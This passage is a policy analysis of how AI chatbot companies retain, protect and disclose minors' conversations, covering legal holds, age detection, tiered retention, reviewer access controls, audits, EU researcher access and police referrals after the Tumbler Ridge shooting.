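In October 2026 the FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This appears to be a separate inquiry. A subpoena does limit what a company can delete, because the company must not destroy records investigators have demanded.

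### When a child dies in the UK

Bereaved parents in the UK have campaigned for years for access to what their children saw and wrote online. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information from online services about how the child used them, but this helps only if the information still exists.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a way to stop companies from deleting data after a child dies. Once a coroner notifies Ofcom of an investigation into the death, Ofcom can send a notice requiring a service to keep information about the child's use of it. The notice lasts for a year, and Ofcom can extend it. In February 2026 the government promised to make these notices routine, so that companies would have to save a child's data within days of the death.

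The duty protects other users because it covers only one named child and has an end date. Data protection law does little to stop companies from keeping a dead child's chats, since it covers only living people, but those chats may also contain friends' secrets.

The Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots is less certain, because it was written mainly for search engines and for services on which users share content with each other. Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, fits that description better than a chatbot that only holds private conversations. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. The coroner's procedure also applies only after a child has died, so a mother in London whose son had stopped eating would have to find another way to save his chats.

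### When a parent asks for deletion after a lawsuit has begun

A legal hold can conflict with a family's right to have data erased. In the US, the hold normally takes precedence for the records it covers. In Europe, the GDPR's exception for legal claims can have the same effect, but the GDPR also allows restriction, which means the company keeps the data but stops using it for almost anything except legal claims. A US court order does not by itself create a legal obligation under the GDPR, because only EU or national law counts for this purpose. A company would therefore have to show that it needs a European child's chats for the case.

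Suppose an 11-year-old American girl has used a chatbot for a year with her father's consent. In March he sues the company on her behalf, alleging that the chatbot encouraged her to skip meals. In May her mother learns that lawyers will read the chats and asks the company to delete them all. COPPA would normally entitle her to this. If she had asked in January, before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, the company should have deleted them. In May it should do the following:

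1. **Stop ordinary use.** The company confirms that she is the girl's parent and records the date of her request. It then stops using the chats for training, product research or personalized replies. The hold requires the company to store the evidence, but gives it no reason to keep profiting from it.

2. **Find every duty that applies.** The father's lawsuit is one. The company's lawyers also check for other lawsuits, police requests and reports of abuse material, since each may cover different messages and end on a different date.

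3. **Decide which records each duty covers.** The father's case probably covers the girl's whole chat history. He may want to show how the advice developed, and the company may argue that she had stopped eating for another reason. If the only lawsuit were a copyright case between other parties, most of her chats would be irrelevant, and the company should delete them unless a judge had issued an order as broad as Wang's.

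4. **Separate the evidence and delete the rest.** Engineers copy the relevant messages and the other records that an incident review would need. They check that the copy is complete and put it where only the legal team and a few named engineers can open it. Then they delete the chats from the ordinary systems, along with anything the hold doesn't cover, and have contractors do the same.

5. **Explain the decision to the mother.** The company tells her, through the family's lawyers if they represent her, what it has deleted, what it has kept and why. She can ask the judge to limit who may read the chats or to seal them. The family must preserve its own copies too, because the duty applies to both sides. Her worry is reasonable: TechSpot describes a case in which a teenager sued four social media companies and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about something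 his father had said about a settlement. His lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

6. **Finish the deletion when the hold ends.** After the case and any appeals are over, the lawyers check whether another duty still applies. If none does, the company deletes the remaining copy, including any held by its lawyers and expert witnesses if the court's rules allow it. The mother should not have to ask again.

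## Which conversations should be kept, and for how long?

A company can apply special rules to minors' conversations only if it knows which users are minors. If a father sues over his 11-year-old daughter's chats, the company learns her age from the lawsuit, but for most accounts it has only the birth date someone typed in at sign-up.

### Can chatbots tell that a user is a child?

Chatbots are good at recognizing children who state their age but poor at recognizing other children. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. They wrote messages for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with misspellings suited to each age, and for a teenager and an adult. Some of the children's messages stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. Others contained only hints, such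 as a question about adding up dimes and pennies. Software entered the messages on the chatbots' public websites without logging in, and after each one asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. The study included 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges.

When a message stated the child's age or grade, the chatbots guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of short chats and 99% of long ones. After a single hint, they did so 19% of the time. After six hints in the same conversation, the figure rose to 42% overall, but it was 67% for the five-year-old and 7% for the 11-year-old. An 11-year-old asking about cells for a science project writes much like a 13-year-old, so the guesses are least accurate near 13, the age at which the US children's privacy rule stops applying.

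No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with an imaginary child, even after guessing that the user was under 13. All five companies' policies barred children from using these services, although Google allowed parent-supervised accounts. In two experiments, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult. In another experiment, ChatGPT calculated from a birth date that the user was five, then replied that the user was really 16.

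Figueira and colleagues suspect the companies of "willful ignorance", partly because the chatbots guessed the ages of teenagers and adults more readily than those of children. The study can't show what the companies intended, and the jump from five to 16 looks more like an arithmetic error. The study also didn't test systems that estimate age from an account's history, because its software never logged in. But it does show that a child could type "i am 9 years old" into a leading chatbot and continue the conversation.

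The researchers then built a chatbot by instructing Google's Gemini 3 model to keep track of the user's likely age, and to end the chat and send the user to a parent once it was confident that the user was under 13. It blocked the child in 59 of the 60 short experiments in which the child stated an age or grade, but in only 6 of the 72 in which the child gave a single hint. All 6 involved the five-year-old.

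This design also creates a new record, because the chatbot sends an administrator its age estimate, a confidence score and its reasons with every exchange. A company that stored these reports would have a history of how young each user seemed, including the adults.

People also struggle to tell whether a user is a minor. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 adults judged a deliberately difficult set of 40 conversations with 72.6% accuracy, which fell to 54.8% on the borderline cases. Having reviewers check uncertain ages would therefore expose more chats by children without settling many of the hardest cases.

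Software that estimates age from voice can also misjudge a child's age or give no answer. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports one set of 756 attempts in which Gemini wrongly placed the speaker over 13 in 6.1% of its usable answers, and Nemotron, an Nvidia model, did so in 17.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no usable answers, so its error rate was 0% if a company treated all missing answers as children and 100% if it treated them as adults.

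### Age prediction and its errors

In January 2026, OpenAI announced the rollout of a system that estimates the ages of ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can classify a user as a minor even if they gave an adult's birth date.

Users whom the age prediction places under 18 get a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards, including less content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The prediction could therefore have affected the advice the 14-year-old got when he asked about his meals. Because the prediction can change, a reviewer who sees only today's age category could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT treated him as a minor in March, so an incident record should include the category that applied on the day of the chat.

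An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says Persona deletes these images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate, which OpenAI stores. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults resented having to share more personal details because the software had misjudged their age. Character.AI also introduced an age-assurance system when it stopped offering open-ended chats to minors, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

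Even an accurate system can make many of these errors. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are minors, and the system detects 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Out of 1,000 users, it would correctly label 90 of the 100 minors and mislabel 45 of the 900 adults. A third of the 135 users it labels as minors would therefore be adults, and it would treat 10 minors, or 1% of all users, as adults.

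The mix of users affects the results as much as the software does. If 400 of an app's 1,000 users were minors, the same system would correctly label 360 of them and wrongly label 30 adults as minors, so only about 8% of the people it labeled as minors would be adults. But it would miss 40 minors, or 4% of all users. Parents need to know how many minors still use the adult version, and a company that publishes only its system's accuracy doesn't tell them.

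If a company keeps minors' chats for a different length of time than adults' chats, these age errors mean it will keep some chats for the wrong length of time. If it deletes minors' chats sooner, the 10 minors it mistook for adults don't get that protection. If it keeps minors' chats longer for safety reviews, it also keeps the chats of the 45 adults it mistook for minors longer than it should. Using the same schedule for everyone would avoid both problems, and the company wouldn't need to know anyone's age to delete a chat on time.

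For safety audits, an age band such as "13 to 15" and the date of the estimate are usually enough. The company doesn't need to keep a history of when a child was awake and what they discussed just because its software used that information to estimate the child's age.

### How long companies keep chats now

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues reviewed six US developers' privacy policies as of May 2025 and found that some developers kept chats indefinitely. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers often had to piece together a company's practices from several documents, and for OpenAI they needed at least six.

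Some companies have since published clearer retention periods, but others still avoid giving a number. Meta's privacy policy lets the company decide case by case how long to keep data, including when it wants to prevent harm or enforce its rules. Meta uses similar wording for data its AI app collects from its smart glasses. *Data Retention Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Character.AI's privacy policy gives no maximum period.

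| Company | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No fixed period; longer if security or the law requires it |
| Anthropic | As long as "reasonably necessary"; the user can delete them | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Up to 2 years for flagged text, up to 7 years for safety scores |
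| Google | 18 months by default | Deletion starts immediately, but reviewed copies stay | 72 hours | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Meta | Case by case | No fixed period | Not saved in Incognito Chat | Case by case |
| Character.AI | No stated maximum | No stated maximum | — | No stated maximum |

A teenager's age can affect what a company stores. Google automatically turns on the setting that saves Gemini chats for users aged 18 or over, so a 15-year-old whom Google treats as an adult could have 18 months of conversations on file without choosing to save them. With the setting off, Google normally keeps a chat for 72 hours.

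Of these services, Meta's Incognito Chat comes closest to keeping nothing. Meta launched it on May 13, 2026, with a gradual rollout in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), Meta says it can't read or save the conversations, and the session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone. Good Morning America reported that users must confirm their age because Meta bars children under 13. The chatbot is also supposed to refuse harmful requests and eventually stop replying to a user who persists.

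If those safeguards fail, there may be nothing to review. A cybersecurity expert warned the BBC about this lack of accountability in a report that Adom Online reprinted as *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot*. MacRumors (2026) similarly points out that the families suing OpenAI would have far less evidence without the chats they recovered. If the boy had asked about his meals in Incognito Chat, his words would be safe from a breach of Meta's servers, but his mother could never find out what the chatbot told him unless he had taken a screenshot.

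Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept most conversations between some business customers and its most capable models for 30 days, even if it had previously agreed to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, each of which could look harmless.

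This policy is aimed at cyberattacks and similar misuse, but the reasoning also applies to children. Adam Raine's parents allege that the number of flagged messages in his chats rose over about five months. A company that deleted each message after checking it could have seen this trend only if it had kept derived data, such as a weekly count. A company that kept chats for 30 days could have seen one month of the trend, which might have been enough to notice the danger but not to reconstruct how it began.

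### A worked example with one million chats a day

An example can illustrate how much keeping conversations longer improves safety. All its numbers are invented, because no company has published the data needed to replace them. Suppose minors have one million conversations a day with a chatbot. In a small number of them, the chatbot does something harmful, and a parent or someone else eventually notices. The company can review the incident only if it still has the conversation by then.

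If the median time for someone to notice a harm is 60 days and the delay follows an exponential distribution, half of the incidents are still unnoticed after 60 days, a quarter after 120 days and an eighth after 180 days. The share noticed within *t* days is 1 − 2^(−t/60). With a 30-day retention period, someone would notice about 29% of incidents (1 − 2^(−0.5)) before the conversations are deleted.

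The company could also keep some conversations longer than others. Suppose its classifier flags 0.5% of conversations, or 5,000 a day, and these include 80% of the harmful incidents. If the company keeps flagged conversations for a year and deletes the rest after 30 days, it can review about 98.5% of the incidents the classifier caught and 29.3% of those it missed, or about 85% of all incidents (0.8 × 98.5% + 0.2 × 29.3%).

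| Retention rule | Incidents the company can review | Chats in storage at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Every chat for 30 days | 29% | 30 million |
| Every chat for 180 days | 88% | 180 million |
| Every chat for a year | 99% | 365 million |
| Flagged chats for a year, others for 30 days | 85% | 32 million |

This approach, called tiered retention, does almost as well as keeping everything for 180 days while storing less than a fifth as many conversations. It does nearly three times as well as the 30-day rule with about 6% more storage. These figures cover only the company's safety copies. A minor who never deletes a chat may still have it in their account, and a family may have a legal right to make the company delete a safety copy early.

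The result depends on how quickly people notice harm. If the median time to notice were 180 days, the company could review 11% of incidents under the 30-day rule and 50% under the 180-day rule. Tiered retention would then do better than either, allowing review of 63%, because the company would still have the flagged chats when later complaints arrived. Even a year would be too short for the slowest complaints.

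A company could measure the delay between a chat and a complaint about it from its own complaints. It should record the date of every complaint, including those that arrive after it has deleted the chat. If it counted only the complaints it could investigate, nearly all of them would fall within the retention period, and the company might wrongly conclude that the period was long enough.

### What happens if the classifier misses more

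The result in this example depends mostly on the classifier's 80% catch rate. If the classifier caught only 50% of harmful incidents, tiered retention would let the company review 64% of all harmful incidents. If it caught 20%, the company could review 43%. The classifier would have to catch about 84% for tiered retention to match the 180-day rule.

Even a mediocre classifier can be useful. The company could get about the same 64% by keeping every chat for 90 days, but it would have to store 90 million conversations instead of 32 million. However, 64% is an average, and the classifier would lead to unfair differences between children. A girl who typed an obvious phrase about self-harm would have her record kept for a year, while a boy whom the chatbot slowly drew into dependence might have his kept for only 30 days.

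Some existing tools scored low in the YouthSafe study, which is a reason to doubt that a classifier would catch 80% of such cases. A company that relied on a weak classifier would mostly keep evidence of harms it already knew about.

Auditors can't easily find the missed incidents by reading chats at random. Suppose 100 of the million conversations each day are harmful, and the classifier catches 80 of them. The other 20 are among 995,000 unflagged chats. An auditor who read 100,000 of those at random would find only two of the missed incidents on average, and would have read many children's private conversations to do so.

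A better approach is to run a second, more sensitive check before the 30 days are up. Software could look for patterns that the main classifier ignores, and auditors could review a sample of the chats it picks out. Complaints from parents could also reveal chats that the classifier missed. If a parent reports harm on day 20 in a conversation that was never flagged, the company still has the chat because it keeps ordinary chats for 30 days, and can use it both to answer the parent and to improve the classifier.

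Keeping only the flagged chat may also preserve too little, because earlier chats that look ordinary may show how the problem began. A company could respond to each flag by also saving the account's previous 30 days of chats, but if each minor had one chat a day and each flag came from a different account, it would store more than 80 million chats instead of 32 million.

The real increase would probably be smaller, because flags tend to cluster in the same accounts. The company could reduce it further by saving earlier chats only after several flags or a single very serious one. It would then have enough context for the cases most like Adam's without storing a month of homework questions whenever a student asked about a violent novel.

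### False flags

Most of the chats the company keeps for a year would be false alarms. The classifier flags 5,000 chats a day, but only 80 of them involve a harmful incident. The other 4,920 might include a health assignment on anorexia, a song lyric about dying, or a worried question about a friend. The company would keep each of these 12 times as long as an ordinary conversation.

Some minors would be falsely flagged more often than others. A teenager who often writes about depression would get more false flags than one who asks only about algebra, even if the chatbot answered both perfectly. A classifier that treats words about sexuality as dangerous could also flag gay teenagers more often than their peers. Only about 1.8 million chats would be flagged, but anyone who stole them would find far more secrets than in a random sample of the same size.

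The company could reduce this problem by checking each flag again within the 30 days that it keeps every chat anyway. Suppose the second check clears 90% of the false flags but also 10% of the real incidents. The company would then hold about 200,000 flagged chats for the full year instead of 1.8 million, and the share of incidents it could review would fall from 85% to 79%.

That seems worthwhile, since the company would store far fewer innocent children's secrets while losing little evidence. Some safety teams might disagree, because the incidents that a second check wrongly clears could be the subtle ones. Either way, when a flag is cleared, the company should restore the chat's original deletion date and erase the risk score, so that no record against the child remains after the conversation is deleted.

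The same principle should apply to real incidents. Storing one chat for a year does not justify keeping a permanent warning on the child's account, and a crisis at 13 should not still affect how a chatbot treats them at 17.

### Backups and proof of deletion

Backups can preserve chats beyond a published retention period of 30 days. If a company kept backups of deleted chats for another 30 days, as OpenAI may do with files from business workspaces, the ordinary conversations in the example would exist for up to 60 days. That would add about 30 million older chats to the 32 million in normal storage.

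These backup copies could be stolen but would rarely help a parent, because searching a backup for one child's conversation can be slow and expensive. A company that wants 60 days of evidence should openly set a 60-day period and keep the chats where it can find and protect them. If it wants only 30 days, it should delete the backups within that limit too.

A company can encrypt each day's chats with a separate key, a secret number that software needs to read them. When the retention period ends, engineers destroy the key, which makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. Before then, the company must move flagged chats and those under a legal hold to storage with a different key. The method fails if someone has kept a copy of the old key or saved the text elsewhere.

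Deleting a chat may also leave behind a version without the user's name. OpenAI's 30-day deletion limit doesn't cover chats it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account. Google says its Gemini settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymized data. A parent who reads "deleted within 30 days" probably wouldn't expect either exception, so a company should state them next to the deadline.

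It is harder to prove that a chat has been deleted than that it still exists. A company can keep a deletion log that records the date, the number of chats and the systems it removed them from, but none of their text. An outside auditor could then test the log by creating accounts, typing distinctive phrases into chats and deleting those chats. After the deletion deadline, the auditor would search for the phrases in the company's databases, restored backups and contractors' systems.

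This test can reveal a failure, but it can't rule out a copy somewhere the auditor didn't search. Technical proof also has weaknesses. TechRepublic reports that Meta publishes logs through the internet company Cloudflare so that outsiders can verify the system behind Incognito Chat. In May 2026, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs and found that 30 had never moved past their starting point and the other 10 had not reached it. The finding raises doubts about whether outsiders could check Meta's promise at the time, but it doesn't show that Meta could read or had kept any conversation.

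## Who should be able to read the stored conversations?

Until a company deletes a chat, somebody may have a good reason to read it. But every additional reader is another person who could leak or misuse what a child wrote. The possible readers do different jobs, and few of them need a child's whole history:

| Reader | Job | What the job usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviewer | Decide whether a flagged chat is dangerous | The flagged messages and enough of the chat to understand them |
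| Outside auditor | Check whether safeguards work | A random sample with age bands but no names |
| Regulator | Check whether the company obeyed the law | The company's own records and sometimes a sample or one child's chats |
| Academic researcher | Measure how common a harm is | A sample or statistics |
| Police | Prevent or investigate a crime | One user's identity and the relevant messages |
| Court | Decide a dispute | Evidence that bears on the case |

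Parents may want access too, but that also depends on how much privacy a teenager should have from them.

### Company staff and contractors

Company reviewers can see the most today. Their access relies on the company's privacy policy and, in Europe, on a legal basis under the GDPR. Anthropic says its employees can't read conversations by default, and that only safety staff who need access to enforce its rules can get it. Google and OpenAI also share some chats with outside contractors.

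Employees with access may look up people they know. In 2010 Google dismissed an engineer for breaking its privacy rules. Gawker, a news site, reported that he had read the chat logs of teenagers he had met through a technology group. His job gave him access to the systems, so a password would not have stopped him. Google said afterwards that it would spend more time checking its access records.

### One flagged chat, step by step

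Hospitals and banks use several controls against this kind of snooping, and a chatbot company could combine them. Suppose a classifier flags the 14-year-old's conversation about his meals.

The software opens a case for the flag and assigns it to a reviewer. Before she can read anything, she has to choose a reason from a short list, such as "possible dangerous diet advice to a minor". She then sees the flagged messages and a few on either side, with the boy's age band instead of his name. She can't search for accounts by name, so she can't look up children she knows.

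The reviewer thinks the advice was harmful and wants to know how the conversation got there. She can open the boy's earlier chats only if a second person, who doesn't report to her, approves. The approver reads her reason and the flagged passage, and gives her 10 days of chats instead of the 30 she asked for. If the boy had written that he was about to hurt himself, she could have opened the history at once, which hospitals call "breaking the glass", and the approver would have checked her decision that afternoon.

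Requiring a second reader for every flagged chat would double the staff needed. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 5,000 chats a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 52 people working eight-hour shifts, and second readers would add another 52. Requiring a second person only to approve access to earlier chats would add about three people, if 5% of cases needed that access.

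The reviewer reads the chats in a secure room, on a computer that blocks copying, printing and downloading. She leaves her phone outside so she can't photograph the screen. A company can block downloads for a contractor who works from home, but it can do little to stop the contractor from photographing the screen. It should therefore let only people who work in the secure room read the most sensitive chats.

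The software records who opened which messages, when and why, without copying the text. The company stores this record where reviewers and engineers can't edit it, and somebody has to check it. Warning signs include a reviewer who returns to an account after closing the case, or an engineer who reads the database directly without a case number. The company should also check the people who approve access requests, because someone who has granted all of the last 3,000 probably isn't reading them.

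On Wednesday the reviewer closes the case, and her access to the boy's chat ends. The safety team writes a test for the bad advice using an invented teenager, so that engineers can fix the problem without seeing the boy's words. His chat will still be deleted on the date that applies to flagged chats.

If the reviewer showed the chat to a friend, the company should dismiss her, or end its contract with her employer if the employer had ignored the problem. It should also tell the family, who otherwise wouldn't know they had grounds to complain. In the UK, knowingly obtaining personal data without permission from the organization that controls it can be a crime.

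Access controls are weakest against the engineers who run the system, because they may be able to bypass the review software. The company can encrypt the chats and require two people to release the key, but a small company may have only a few engineers, all with access to everything.

### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

An outside auditor can check whether these controls exist and whether the safeguards work, but only if the company cooperates or a law compels it to. In the US, the main new arrangement is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies, with SpaceX listed for Musk's side, later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31.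 They set no date for the auditors to finish.

The accord doesn't appear to give these auditors a right to read users' conversations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes their job as assessing whether a company's internal controls work. Those controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. The list doesn't include chats or children's safety. The controls do cover models already in use, so an auditor could argue that checking them requires reading some real conversations, but the company could refuse.

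The choice of auditor is also a weak point because the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep the most serious risks out of the audit. Desai's objection is sound, although she runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

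An audit can also miss a serious failure. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its audit covered the period when Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. If chatbot companies adopted these terms for child safety, an auditor could draw a random sample of minors' chats, with no say from the company, and read it in the company's secure room.

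### Regulators and courts

Regulators can demand records that auditors have to request. In an investigation, the FTC can order a company to hand over documents, and state attorneys general have similar powers. European data protection authorities can get access to any personal data they need for their work. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission and the responsible national regulator can also get the data they need to check whether a very large service complies with the act, as Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission explains.

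A regulator rarely needs to start by reading the chats. To find out whether a company ignored warnings about children, it can ask how many flags there were, when staff reviewed them and what they did next. It can then ask for the text of a sample to check that those records are accurate. Limiting what it collects matters because government agencies can lose data too. In a theft disclosed in 2015, hackers stole records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. Many of the files came from background checks and included details of people's mental health and drug use.

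Regulators can also act too slowly or ask for too little, and the FTC may have done both when it sent questions to seven chatbot companies in 2025.

Courts get conversations in lawsuits through the evidence rules, and judges decide what is relevant and who may see it. They can allow too much access, as with the 20 million ChatGPT logs, or too little, as with Sewell Setzer's last messages.

### Can researchers use the Digital Services Act?

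Academic researchers have no general legal right to see the chats a US company stores. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets some of them request internal data from very large online services if the research concerns "systemic risks" such as harm to minors.

A researcher applies through an online portal to a national regulator, which checks whether the applicant belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), the regulator also decides how the researcher will see the data and can require a secure processing environment, which is a physical or virtual room with security controls. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for many of the large American services, explains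 in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that an application for personal data must also comply with the GDPR. It can end a researcher's access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq.

The checks are strict partly because researchers have misused data before. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from a University of Cambridge academic whose personality quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

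So far, the DSA process has protected the data much better than it has helped research. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on February 19, 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests and security. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and nobody had obtained access. The official who gave these figures said the process was improving.

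On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which gave OpenAI four months to comply with the additional duties, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will therefore be able to use Article 40 of the Act for ChatGPT from January 2027, but whether that article covers chatbot conversations is unsettled.

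The DSA designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but a teenager who confides in ChatGPT usually isn't searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. But they argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators agree, a researcher could ask for a sample of minors' chats about food to study how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice.

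Article 40 also lets a wider group of researchers, including some at nonprofits, collect publicly accessible data from a service. This helps them study posts on a social network but not private chats. Smaller chatbots are outside the scheme because the Commission can designate a service only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had about 12 million worldwide.

### When can a company call the police?

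Police in the US usually need a warrant to get the contents of a user's chats. In an emergency, the Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require a covered company to give police the contents without one if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Congress wrote the law in 1986 for services that carry or store people's communications, and it is unclear how far it covers conversations with a chatbot.

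Companies' rules use similar language. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

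In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for minors. If a user under 18 was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

The EU requires more from hosting services, which store information for their users. Under the DSA, they must promptly inform the authorities if they learn of anything that makes them suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than a credible and imminent plan. But it is unclear whether providing private chats with an AI makes a company a hosting service.

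### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and hadn't told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but found no "credible and imminent planning". The controls on reading worked much as they should have, since a classifier flagged the account and people reviewed it, and the dispute is about what the reviewers decided.

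In lawsuits filed by September 2026, the families' lawyers give a different account of who made the decision, claiming that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. The company's records of who opened the case, what they recommended and who approved the outcome could help a court determine who made the decision, which is another reason to keep them.

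The shooter may have been a minor when OpenAI reviewed her chats. She was 18 in February 2026, so she was 17 when OpenAI banned her account in June 2025, unless her birthday fell between mid-February and the date of the ban. O'Leary didn't give the shooter's age in the letter or say whether OpenAI treated the account as a minor's.

After the shooting, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about the shooter and her use of ChatGPT. It also found and shared a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. If OpenAI had deleted everything about the first account after 180 days, as in the sample retention clause, the record would have been gone by the time of the attack. A company that decides not to report a threat should therefore keep its record of the threat longer than it keeps an ordinary flag, perhaps for a year.

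O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. Altman apologized to the town, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. The province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

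### The case for telling the police more often

A chatbot company may be the only one that knows about a threat, but it can't judge the threat well on its own because it sees what the user types and not whether there are guns in the house. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and that police had once seized guns there and later returned them. OpenAI's report might have looked much more alarming to someone who knew this.

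Human confidants also break confidentiality to save lives. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A company that reviews a threat and can identify the user is in a somewhat similar position, though its reviewers have never met the user and may have no clinical training.

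The Tarasoff case also shows the limits of calling the police. The therapist had reported his patient to the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. He later killed Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. Nobody can know whether a report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### The case against making the chatbot an informant

The main objection is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose ten million minors use a chatbot and ten of them will attack someone in the next year. A system that flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others would still produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the company reported everyone the system flagged, fewer than one report in 1,000 would identify a future attacker. If expert reviewers cleared 99% of the false alarms without missing a real attacker,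 the police would still visit about 11 minors because of false alarms for every real attacker they visited.

Those visits can do serious harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose school used software to monitor students' messages. The software flagged an offensive joke she had made about killing people, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in jail.

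A reviewer who reads only part of a conversation could put a child who is in danger at home in greater danger. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his stepfather, who has been beating him. A reviewer who reads only the threat might report him as a suspect, and officers might then question him in front of the man he is afraid of. He told the chatbot something he couldn't tell an adult, and he would probably not confide in a chatbot again.

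Other minors who heard about a police referral might also stop asking for help. The 1997 experiment with recordings of a doctor's visit suggests that clear limits on confidentiality would reduce trust less than this argument assumes. But the students heard about the limits from a doctor they could question. A teenager may never read a chatbot's rules on police referrals, and would feel betrayed by a secret exception to confidentiality.

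### A narrower rule for referrals

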